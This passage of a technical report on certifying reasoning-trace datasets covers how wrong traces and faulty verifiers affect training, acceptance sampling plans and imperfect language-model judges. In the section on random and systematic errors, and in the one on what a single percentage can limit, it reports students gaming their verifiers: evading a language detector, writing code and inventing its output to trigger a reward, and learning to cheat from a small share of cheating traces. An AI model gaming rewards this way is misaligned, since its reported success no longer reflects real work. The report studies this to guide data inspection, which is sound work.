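Points on different tests are not equivalent, so the agreement may be partly luck. If losses stay proportional at low rates, a lot with 3% wrong would lower the student's score by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and a lot with 1% wrong by no more than 0.2. Many buyers would not notice the difference. But none of these studies measured losses at such low rates. The lowest share Plesner and colleagues tried was 5%, and their interval there was even wider than at 20%.

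The losses also depend on the student. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted 0% to 90% of the answer keys for two model families. Once half of the keys were wrong, Llama deteriorated on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems. They attribute such failures to a lack of earlier training in the subject, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise ties tolerance to how well the model already fits the task. A limit based on Qwen's results in mathematics could therefore be too lax for subjects in which the student is weak, which are the ones where a lab most needs new data.

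### Random and systematic errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards and propose that the structure of the errors determines the kind of damage to training, while the error rate determines only the amount. They take the distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). A random error depends only on whether the attempt is right, as when the verifier flips one verdict in five by chance. A systematic error depends on the question or on what the student wrote, and the student can learn to trigger or avoid it.

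Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task whose answers a program can always check correctly, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Randomly flipping a moderate share of its verdicts slowed learning but left the final score much the same. An extreme case of systematic false alarms, in which the verifier rejected every answer written in English, had the same effect. Nearly all correct answers were rejected at first, until one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to evade the language detector.

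Systematic misses did lasting damage. When the verifier passed any attempt that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% (both figures as Gupta and Joshi give them), because students wrote code and invented its output, whereas those that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum properly. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They use a perfect verifier to score every attempt that contains the trigger against the other attempts at the same problem, then average the results. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau.

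Another of their experiments most cleanly separates the effect of the error rate from the effect of which errors are accepted. The verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one, either on both sides of it or on only one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers, yet the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because it consistently pushed their guesses in one direction. An inspector who compared the two verifiers by their error rates before training would have chosen the worse one.

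The explanation fits these cases well, but random errors can still do substantial harm. Gupta and Joshi cite one set-up in which independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The harm also depends on how the errors are grouped. With 10% of results inverted, Plesner and colleagues' best scores were 0.891 when flips affected all attempts at a problem together, 0.864 when they affected single attempts, and 0.854 when they affected single test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Lv and colleagues had considered flips on single attempts nearly harmless.

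Wrong answer keys are a harder test. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a faulty verifier slows learning and when it reverses it. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the outcome depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false alarm rate}.$$

The student learns more slowly as $J$ falls towards 0, stops learning at 0, and gets worse below 0. Suppose a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, and a wrong attempt matches a wrong key with probability $q$. A right attempt then fails with probability $w$ and a wrong one passes with probability $wq$, so $J = 1 - w - wq = 1 - w(1+q)$. At 3% wrong keys, $J$ is at least 0.94, so learning should be only slightly slower. The effect of a 50% error rate depends on the kind of error. Inverting the grades on half of the questions brings $J$ to 0, but getting half of the keys wrong leaves $J$ above 0 unless every wrong attempt matches the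 wrong key.

When every key is wrong, however, the formula misranks which kinds of wrong keys do the most harm. Zhu and Kang found that using random integers as keys pushed the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level, while using the model's own mistakes did not. The formula predicts that the model's own mistakes should do the most harm, because the model often repeats them, and that random numbers should leave it roughly where it started. One possible reason for the result is that random keys reward only lucky guesses, so the model learns to guess.

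The structural explanation therefore holds in a narrower form. If a student can learn to trigger a miss, the error rate before training does little to predict the damage. For other errors, the loss grows with the error rate. Even for this narrower claim the evidence is limited, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. The evidence for imitation is even more limited. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated errors but few that corrupt every later step.

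### What a single percentage can limit

Two versions of the lot of a million traces could each have 10,000 defects but affect a student differently. In the first, the defects are arithmetic slips scattered over all kinds of problem. Most other traces for the same kinds of problem are right, and the slips have little in common for a student to learn. In the second, the defects are the lot's only traces about price cuts, and every one makes the £48 mistake of adding 20% of the reduced price back on. The student would see one consistent wrong method and no examples of the right one. Its average score might barely change, but it would probably get this kind of problem wrong every time.

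Both lots have an error rate of exactly 1%, so a sampling plan would treat them alike. A percentage limit suits the first, where the harm depends on the number of errors, but it is misleading for the second.

The second kind of lot is plausible, since a single mechanical fault caused 94% of the wrong expected outputs in the audit of synthetic programming tasks for the X-Coder models. A recipient should therefore set a second rule alongside the percentage limit. If inspectors find the same cause behind several defects, the producer must find and fix every trace it affected, even if the lot is within the limit. Inspectors can apply this rule only if they record the cause of each defect. Traces that demonstrate cheating need an even stricter rule, because Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to cheat after training on a set in which only 1.2% of traces showed cheating.

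### Deriving a limit from an experiment

A lab can measure the tolerable rate of scattered errors for its own student and training method. It starts with a set of traces that experts have checked thoroughly, because hidden errors in the "clean" set would blur the comparison. It then makes several copies and replaces a different known share of the traces in each with wrong ones for the same problems, so that the copies differ only in their errors. It trains the student on each copy with several random seeds and plots the drop in accuracy against the share of errors. The rejectable rate is the share at which this drop reaches the largest amount the lab will accept. The acceptable rate is lower, and how much lower depends on what the producer can achieve.

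Testing the limit directly takes many training runs. Suppose every 1% of errors in the data lowers the score by 0.15 points, and repeated runs on the same data differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, about what Plesner and colleagues saw with correct rewards. Training on a lot with 3% errors would then lower the score by 0.45 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the lab would need nearly 80 runs on clean data and as many on data with 3% errors.

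Measuring the effect of larger error rates and fitting a line down to zero takes less compute than measuring small rates directly. With five runs each at 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.02 points per 1% of errors. If the measured slope is 0.15, its upper 95% bound is about 0.185. A lab that will accept a loss of half a point would then set the rejectable rate at 0.5 / 0.185, or 2.7%, rather than the 3.3% it would get from the measured slope. At the 64 GPU-hours that Plesner and colleagues needed per run, the 20 runs would take 1,280 GPU-hours. This method assumes that the relationship is linear between 0% and 10%, where the experiment has no data.

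The method also assumes that the injected errors resemble natural ones, and this assumption can fail badly. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, the 2B student's MATH-500 score fell 5 points when a quarter of the traces were made thoroughly flawed, but only 4 points when all of the traces had wrong answers that had arisen naturally. Per wrong trace, the artificial errors did about five times as much damage, so a limit derived from them would be about five times too strict for a lot with natural defects.

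A limit based on artificial errors can also be too lax. Plesner and colleagues' student model tolerated inverted rewards on 20% of problems, but its best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.704 when a small judge model (4 billion parameters) replaced the real tests. That was a single run, and the judge's error rate may have been higher than 20%. Even so, results from random flips would not have predicted a loss that large.

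The best errors to inject are therefore defects that experts have confirmed in earlier lots from the same process. Traces that the verifier rejected are far easier to collect, but they contain mistakes it can catch, while the defects left in a lot are the ones it missed. A training set of 3,000 traces with 30% wrong needs 900 defective traces, and at an error rate of 1% to 3%, finding that many would take 30,000 to 90,000 accepted traces. A second, different verifier can select suspect traces for the experts to check, but errors that both verifiers miss will still be absent from the experiment.

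## Sampling plans and the number of traces to check

Once the two sides have agreed on error rates of 1% and 3% and on risks of 5% and 10%, they can calculate how many traces an expert has to check. For the lot of a million traces, the expert has to check 390 in a single fixed sample, or about half that on average if the expert can stop as soon as the result is clear. Both figures assume that the expert never makes a mistake, but real verifiers do, so the number needed in practice is higher.

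### Finding the smallest plan

A single sampling plan consists of a sample size $n$ and an acceptance number $c$. An inspector picks $n$ traces at random, and the lot passes if at most $c$ of them are defective. Let $X$ be the number of defects in the sample, $p_a$ and $p_r$ the acceptable and rejectable error rates, $\alpha$ the producer's risk and $\beta$ the consumer's risk. The plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

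$$P(X \le c \mid p_a) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad P(X \le c \mid p_r) \le \beta.$$

The agreed risks of 5% and 10% are customary. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, says they come from experience and suggests a lower consumer's risk where defects are costly.

For a large lot with error rate $p$, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d} p^d (1-p)^{n-d}.$$

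No formula gives the sample size $n$ and acceptance number $c$ directly, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* points out, so a computer has to search for them. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple search that starts at $c = 0$. For each $c$, it finds the smallest sample that protects the consumer and the largest that still protects the producer. The search stops if the smallest is no larger than the largest, and otherwise raises $c$ by one and repeats.

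With an acceptance number of 0, the consumer needs at least 76 checks but the producer can allow at most 5, so no sample size satisfies both. The requirements still conflict at an acceptance number of 6, where the consumer needs at least 349 checks and the producer can allow at most 329. At 7, the consumer needs at least 390 and the producer can allow at most 399, so any sample size in that range works. The smallest plan is therefore to check 390 traces and accept the lot if 7 or fewer are defective.

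### The operating characteristic curve

The same formula gives the plan's chance of accepting a lot at any error rate:

| True error rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lot passes | 99.9% | 95.5% | 48.0% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

At a 2% error rate, a lot has a roughly even chance of passing. A producer who wants lots to pass reliably has to keep the error rate at 1% or below, and a recipient who would be unhappy with 2% needs a plan with a lower rejectable rate. Lowering that rate from 3% to 2% while keeping the other terms would take about 1,235 checks, with an acceptance number of 18. Only checking every trace can achieve the ideal curve, where the chance of acceptance drops straight from 100% to 0% at a single error rate.

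The ratio between the two rates determines the acceptance number, and their magnitude then determines the sample size. The limits suggested earlier for critical defects, 0.1% and 0.3%, have the same ratio as 1% and 3%, so the acceptance number stays at 7, but the sample grows tenfold, to about 3,920.

### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

It may seem odd that 390 traces are enough for a lot of a million. Strictly speaking, the binomial formula describes an inspector who puts each trace back before picking the next. An inspector who never checks the same trace twice learns slightly more from each check, because every trace removed changes what remains. But taking 390 traces out of a million leaves the remainder almost unchanged, and the typical sampling error shrinks by a factor of only

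$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{390}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.9998.$$

The exact calculation, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, gives the following sample sizes for the same terms:

| Traces in the lot | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 286 |
| 10,000 | about 387 |
| 1,000,000 | 390 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 390 |

Sampling a fixed percentage of the data is therefore a bad rule. A 1% sample is 10 traces from a lot of 1,000, which is far too few, and 10,000 traces from a lot of a million, which is about 25 times as many as are needed to decide whether to accept the lot.

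Wrongly accepting a larger lot does more harm, since it lets in a million traces rather than a thousand. The recipient can therefore ask for a lower consumer's risk. Lowering it from 10% to 1% means checking about 755 traces in all, with an acceptance number of 12.

Klie and colleagues say their model assumes that errors occur independently. The formulas hold without that assumption if the inspector takes a simple random sample, picking each trace separately, because it then doesn't matter how the defects are spread through the lot. Picking problems at random and checking all eight traces for each is a different design, and it usually requires more checks.

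### Plans that allow no defects

The simplest plan accepts a lot only if the sample contains no defects. If a share $p$ of the lot is defective, the chance of picking $n$ good traces in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the inspector needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no defect found |
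|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The last figure is for a very large lot. In a lot of a million traces, the sample would be about 3% of the lot, which lowers the required sample to roughly 29,500 traces.

The drawback is that good lots often fail. A lot with 0.1% of its traces wrong has a tenth of the error rate the first plan allows, but there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 sampled traces is wrong and the lot fails. To pass 95% of the time, a producer would need an error rate of about 0.017%, one fifty-eighth of the limit.

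In the shared example, a recipient could get the agreed protection against lots with 3% wrong by checking 76 traces instead of 390 and accepting the lot only if none is wrong. But a lot with 1% wrong would then fail 53% of the time, so the producer would have to throw away many good lots. Plans of this kind suit defects that should almost never occur and that the producer can nearly eliminate.

### Checking in two stages

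A clearly good or clearly bad lot often takes fewer than 390 checks to identify. A double sampling plan therefore starts with a smaller sample and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. ISO has a separate standard for these plans, *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2017), with tables arranged by the two error rates.

A table in the University of York's *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* gives a suitable plan for the shared example. The inspector checks 240 traces, accepts the lot if 3 or fewer are defective, and rejects it if more than 8 are. If 4 to 8 are defective, the inspector checks another 240 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most 8 defective traces. At an error rate of 1%, the inspector needs the second sample 22% of the time and checks about 293 traces on average. At 3%, the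 first sample is usually inconclusive, and the average rises to about 391, slightly more than with the single plan.

Double sampling works badly when each round of testing is slow. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of microbiological tests on food, which can take two or three days. This delay matters less for traces, because an expert can begin the second sample as soon as they finish the first.

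### Deciding after every trace

The mathematician Abraham Wald took the idea further in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every single check. The test keeps a running score of how much better an error rate of 3% explains the results than an error rate of 1%. After $n$ traces with $d$ defects, the score is

$$S = d \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + (n-d)\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99}.$$

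Each defect adds 1.099 to the score and each clean trace subtracts 0.0204. As Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* explains, the two agreed risks determine the limits. The inspector accepts the lot when the score falls to $\ln(\beta/(1-\alpha)) = -2.25$, rejects it when the score reaches $\ln((1-\beta)/\alpha) = 2.89$, and otherwise checks another trace. Expressed as a number of defects, the rule is

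$$\text{accept if } d \le 0.0182n - 2.01, \qquad \text{reject if } d \ge 0.0182n + 2.58.$$

A lot passes if the first 111 traces checked have no defects. Each defect found delays acceptance by about 55 traces, so the lot can pass after 166 traces with one defect or 220 with two. Three defects among the first 22 traces are enough to reject the lot.

The average number of checks is roughly the average final score divided by the average change per trace. At an error rate of 1%, the score falls by an average of 0.00922 per trace. It ends near −2.25 in 95% of inspections and near 2.89 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.99. An inspection therefore takes about 216 checks on average. The same calculation gives 181 checks at an error rate of 3%. According to *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, Wald's test comes close to minimising the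 average number of checks.

Lots whose error rate falls between the two rates need the most checks, about 290 on average when roughly 1.8% of the traces are wrong. Individual inspections can take much longer, because the score can stay between the two limits. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping when the number of checks reaches the single plan's sample size, then using that plan's acceptance number to decide. This cap changes both risks somewhat, so the two sides should recalculate them before agreeing to it.

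The single plan also allows a simpler shortcut. The eighth defect settles the matter, so the inspector can stop there without changing either risk. Here is how the plans compare:

| Plan | Average checks at 1% wrong | Average checks at 3% wrong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| Single, stopping at the eighth defect | 387 | 260 | 390 |
| Double | 293 | 391 | 480 |
| Sequential, without a cap | 216 | 181 | none |

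BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the international standard, allows sequential plans for a single isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected error rate is well below 10%. The million traces meet both conditions. The sequential plan is the best choice when expert checks are expensive and happen one after another. A lab that has to book several experts in advance may prefer the single plan, which requires more checks but fixes their number beforehand.

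### Looking at the results early

Wald's test lets an inspector check the results after every trace because its limits account for the repeated checks. A fixed plan assumes a single check at the end. Suppose an inspector using the plan of 390 looks at the results after 50 traces, sees no defects and accepts the lot. A lot with 3% wrong traces has a 22% chance of producing 50 clean ones. Some of the other lots with 3% wrong would still pass after all 390, so the early check raises the consumer's risk from 10% to about 27%.

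Repeated checks also make an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable. The 95% applies to a single interval, calculated from a sample whose size the inspector fixed in advance. If the inspector recalculates the interval after every trace and stops when it looks favourable, each recalculation is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each trace is checked, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true error rate. Statisticians call these intervals "anytime-valid" because they remain valid whenever the inspector stops.

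One way to construct them starts with a set of weights $w(\theta)$ over the possible error rates, which the inspector chooses before seeing any results. For each candidate rate $p$, the inspector then calculates

$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^d (1-\theta)^{n-d}\, w(\theta)\, d\theta}{p^d (1-p)^{n-d}}.$$

This ratio measures how much better the weighted mixture of rates predicts the results than $p$ does. It starts at 1. If $p$ is the true rate, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The inspector can therefore discard every rate whose ratio has reached 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

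A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than an ordinary exact method. Suppose the inspector finds 4 defects in 390 traces. The ordinary exact 95% interval runs from 0.28% to 2.6%. The confidence sequence runs from 0.16% to 3.2% with the weights $w(\theta) = 49(1-\theta)^{48}$, under which the mean error rate is 2%. Evenly spread weights would raise the upper limit to 4.3%, because most of the weight would be on error rates far higher than anyone expects.

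When the aim is a decision, this method can require only a few more traces than Wald's test. To keep the consumer's risk at 10%, the inspector can accept the lot as soon as the ratio for 3% reaches 10. With the same weights, this takes 116 clean traces, compared with 111 for Wald's test. The inspector also gets a valid estimate of the error rate at every point, which Wald's test does not provide.

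### A decision or an estimate

The Clopper-Pearson method is the usual way to calculate an exact interval from a fixed sample. If the sample contains $k$ defects, the lower end of the 95% interval is the error rate at which $k$ or more defects would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer defects would occur 2.5% of the time. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, works poorly when defects are rare. If the inspector finds none, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

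If a sample of 390 traces contains seven defects, the interval for the error rate is about 0.7% to 3.7%, and the lot passes. With eight defects, the interval is about 0.9% to 4.0%, and the lot fails even though the evidence about the error rate is nearly the same. Any pass/fail rule has a cutoff, so the two sides have to set it before inspection begins. A report on the lot should give the interval as well as the verdict.

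Accepting the lot at 7 or fewer defects amounts to accepting it when a one-sided 90% upper bound on its error rate is at most 3%. The confidence interval for 7 defects has an upper limit of 3.7% because it is two-sided and has a higher confidence level.

### Tests on language datasets

Klie and colleagues compared how many items must be checked to estimate an error rate and to decide whether to accept a batch, in two settings. In the strict setting, the acceptable and rejectable error rates are 1% and 3%, the producer's risk is 1%, and the confidence interval for the estimate must be accurate to within 1 percentage point. In the relaxed setting, the rates are 2% and 5%, the producer's risk is 5%, and the interval must be accurate to within 2 points. They list consumer's risks of 10% and 20%, but exact calculation shows that their plans are stricter and fit risks of 5% and 10%.

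They conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to 50% for lots of 1,000 items. Their strict single plan is to check 428 items and accept the lot if 8 or fewer are wrong. They give the relaxed plan as 425 items, also with 8 errors allowed, but 425 must be a misprint for 245. A sample of 425 from a good lot, with 2% of items wrong, would contain 8.5 errors on average, so about half of such lots would fail.

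They also simulated 1,000 inspections of each of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, has errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%). IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has 499 errors in 24,799 items (2.01%). The average number of items checked was:

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
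|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan with early stopping | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential plan with a cap | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Interval, assuming the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Interval, assuming the rejectable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

Nearly all the simulated inspections rejected CoNLL, as they should have. In the strict setting, IMDB's error rate lies between the two limits, and the results were mixed. In the relaxed setting, its error rate is almost exactly the acceptable rate, and most methods usually accepted the dataset.

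Most of the reduction in checks comes from stopping early. With IMDB in the relaxed setting, the capped sequential plan took 40% fewer checks than the interval with the lower check count, while the single plan took more. The reduction also depends on how accurate the interval has to be, which is chosen separately from the two risks. Klie and colleagues describe the guarantees as the same, but an interval also gives an estimate of the error rate.

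One of their results looks wrong. They report an average of 620 checks for IMDB in the relaxed setting, using the sequential plan without a cap, but Wald's formula gives at most about 165 at that error rate. Their figure for the strict setting, 627, roughly matches the formula.

### The chance that an accepted lot is good

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a bad lot has a 10% chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as a 90% chance that an accepted lot is good, and even Klie and colleagues describe acceptance as giving a probability that the lot's error rate is below the acceptable rate. The chance that an accepted lot is good also depends on how many bad lots the producer submits.

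Suppose every lot has either 1% or 3% of its traces wrong, and the inspector uses the plan of 390. Bayes' theorem then gives:

| Share of submitted lots that are bad | Chance that an accepted lot is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The misreading is about right when half of the submitted lots are bad. To state the probability that an accepted lot is bad, a recipient needs a prior, which is an estimate of how common bad lots are among those submitted. The recipient could base it on earlier lots from the same process, but for a single dataset from an unfamiliar producer it would be mostly a guess. Without a prior, the recipient can still say that the plan would reject a lot with 3% wrong traces at least 90% of the time.

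### China's sampling rule for training data

China's standards include a sampling plan for AI training data, although it tests for unsafe content rather than wrong answers. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's standards body, published the plan in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company that offers such a service must manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Its appendix of reference methods keeps both numbers but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video.

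With a sample of exactly 4,000, the rule allows up to 160 failing items. A normal approximation gives its operating characteristic curve:

| True share of failing items | 3% | 3.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the data passes | over 99.9% | 96% | 52% | 7% | 0.2% |

Data exactly at the 4% limit passes about half the time. At the customary risks of 5% and 10%, the plan distinguishes data with 3.5% failing from data with 4.4% failing. It needs ten times as many checks as the plan for the million traces, which only has to distinguish 1% from 3%. Because 4,000 checks is only a minimum, a company that narrowly failed could keep checking until its pass rate reached 96%, which would weaken the test in the same way as looking early.

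The 2025 standard has a different rule for the accuracy of annotated data, which is closer to the correctness of reasoning traces. The company must manually sample every batch used to teach a model its tasks, and annotate the batch again if the sample contains inaccurate content. Read literally, this plan allows no defects in the sample, but the rule gives no sample size. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), a draft companion standard on annotation, requires only "a certain amount" of data. With a sample of 10, a batch with 3% errors would pass 74% of the time, while with a sample of 390, a batch with 1% errors would pass only 2% of the time.

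## Certifying a lot with an imperfect verifier

The plan of 390 checks relies on an expert to decide whether each sampled trace is defective. A language model could judge all million traces instead, but a lab can't use its verdicts alone to estimate the lot's error rate when that rate is 1% to 3%. A typical judge makes far more mistakes than there are defects, and measuring those mistakes precisely enough takes many more expert checks than inspecting the lot directly. A judge can still save the experts some work if the calculation doesn't depend on knowing the judge's error rates.

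Anyone looking up those rates will find "false positive" used with two opposite meanings. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a statistical paper, uses it for a correct response that the judge flags as wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a wrong answer that earns a reward. "Miss" (a defective trace passes) and "false alarm" (a correct trace is rejected) avoid the ambiguity. Confusing the two rates for the judge described below would lead a lab to expect flags on 34% of a good lot instead of 17%.

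### How often verifiers are wrong

The simplest verifier extracts a trace's final answer and compares it with the stored answer by fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule sets on model solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the rules passed were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected up to 22% on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on general science questions. Many of these correct answers were rejected because they were written differently from the stored answer, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

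The 99% is the share of passed answers that are right, so it doesn't by itself establish a low miss rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. If 70% of all the answers were right, the 99% figure would imply that about 2% of the wrong ones passed. In a lot with 1% wrong traces, 99% of passed traces would be right even if the verifier passed everything.

An answer checker's error rates depend heavily on how a developer sets up its rules. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically identical rewrites. One configuration accepted any answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. No answer checker can detect a false step or a wrong answer key.

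Test suites for programs tend to err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass every test in the suite. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer suite had also rejected correct programs.

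Judges both accept wrong solutions (misses) and reject correct ones (false alarms). Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues, using the MATH-500 set of competition problems, measured 33.6% misses and 16.2% false alarms for a language model, compared with no misses and 10.4% false alarms for a rule checker. The balance varies by model. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, missed 2.0% of artificially corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

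Proof checkers come closest to being perfect verifiers, but only for one part of the job. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check that the statement matches the intended problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge released in November 2026, in 175,187 machine-written files, shows how these two questions are separate. A critic, Nielsen, objected that one intermediate geometric condition was defined as simply "true", and concluded that the archive proved nothing.

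Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, argues that three things need separate checks: whether the conclusion follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement is the intended one. An empty intermediate step affects none of them. Schiller compiled the whole archive without errors in 52 hours. The theorem's formal statement is the standard one from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and Lean reports that the theorem depends only on the three usual axioms. Schiller did not study the mathematics or rerun the proof through independent checkers, and does not present the audit as certifying the proof.

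Mathematicians know what the Riemann hypothesis should look like in Lean, but perhaps nobody has read the statements in a lot of 125,000 formal problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. These counts are not an error rate, because many of the variants overlap and most of the warnings are unconfirmed.

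Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A translator who overlooks this can turn a hard problem into a trivial or false one. The kernel's miss rate for such faults is 100%, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. An expert who inspects formal traces should therefore spend the time comparing the statement with the original problem and leave the proof to the kernel.

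### Whether judges read the reasoning

For ordinary traces, only a person or a judge can check the steps. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether judges do check them. CoT-Pass@k measures reasoning ability by counting a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning.

They took 720 model solutions with right answers, from mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged copies of each by editing the text automatically. One copy had a single number changed in the middle of the solution. Another lost the last quarter of its reasoning but kept its answer. A third had only its final answer changed. In the fourth, the same wrong answer replaced the right one wherever it appeared. Three judges then assessed every copy three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the shares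 they accepted:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on acceptance, and deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered it by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but they accepted more of them when the reasoning also contained the wrong answer, even though that version has more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. R1-distill, the judge the measure's inventors chose, accepted most wrong answers either way.

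None of the three judges was a leading laboratory's flagship model, and the team did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps. A sensible reader might forgive one altered digit, but natural errors are often just as minor. When Yeadon and colleagues examined their 24 physics traces with a right answer and a false step, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the others, the error was in an exploratory passage, was later repaired, concerned a side remark, or was too small to affect the conclusion. If the producer and recipient count such steps as defects, they can't rely on judges like these three to find them.

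### The apparent error rate

Suppose a share $p$ of the lot is defective, and the judge has a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $f$. It flags the defects it doesn't miss, plus some of the correct traces. The share it flags, or apparent error rate, is

$$a = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

With the rates that Cai and colleagues measured for their judge, a lot with 1% wrong and a lot with 3% wrong look almost the same:

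$$0.01 \times 0.664 + 0.99 \times 0.162 = 16.7\%,$$
$$0.03 \times 0.664 + 0.97 \times 0.162 = 17.7\%.$$

In the better lot, only about 4% of the flagged traces are defective. The rest are false alarms.

The lab needs about 12,000 judged traces to tell 16.7% from 17.7% with the agreed risks of 5% and 10%. A model can produce these without human effort. The figure of 12,000 assumes that the lab knows the judge's error rates exactly.

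Solving the formula for $p$ shows what happens if it doesn't:

$$p = \frac{a - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

This correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and comes from medical testing. The denominator is the same $J$ that governs how fast a student learns from a faulty verifier, and here it is 0.502. If the lab's figure for the false alarm rate is half a point too low, its estimate of the lot's error rate is therefore about one point too high, and a lot with 1% wrong appears to have 2%. Fixing the false alarm rate to within half a point, with 95% confidence, requires

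$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.162 \times 0.838}{0.005^2} \approx 21{,}000$$

expert checks of correct traces. The direct plan needs 390. To find 21,000 correct traces in the lot, the experts would also have to inspect a few hundred defective ones, and by then they would know the lot's error rate to within about 0.15 points without any help from the judge.

Even this wouldn't help with the edited numbers in the middle of a solution, because the judges' miss rate and false alarm rate added up to about 100%, so $J$ was about 0. The apparent error rate is then the same whatever the true rate is, and no number of judged traces can separate a good lot from a bad one.

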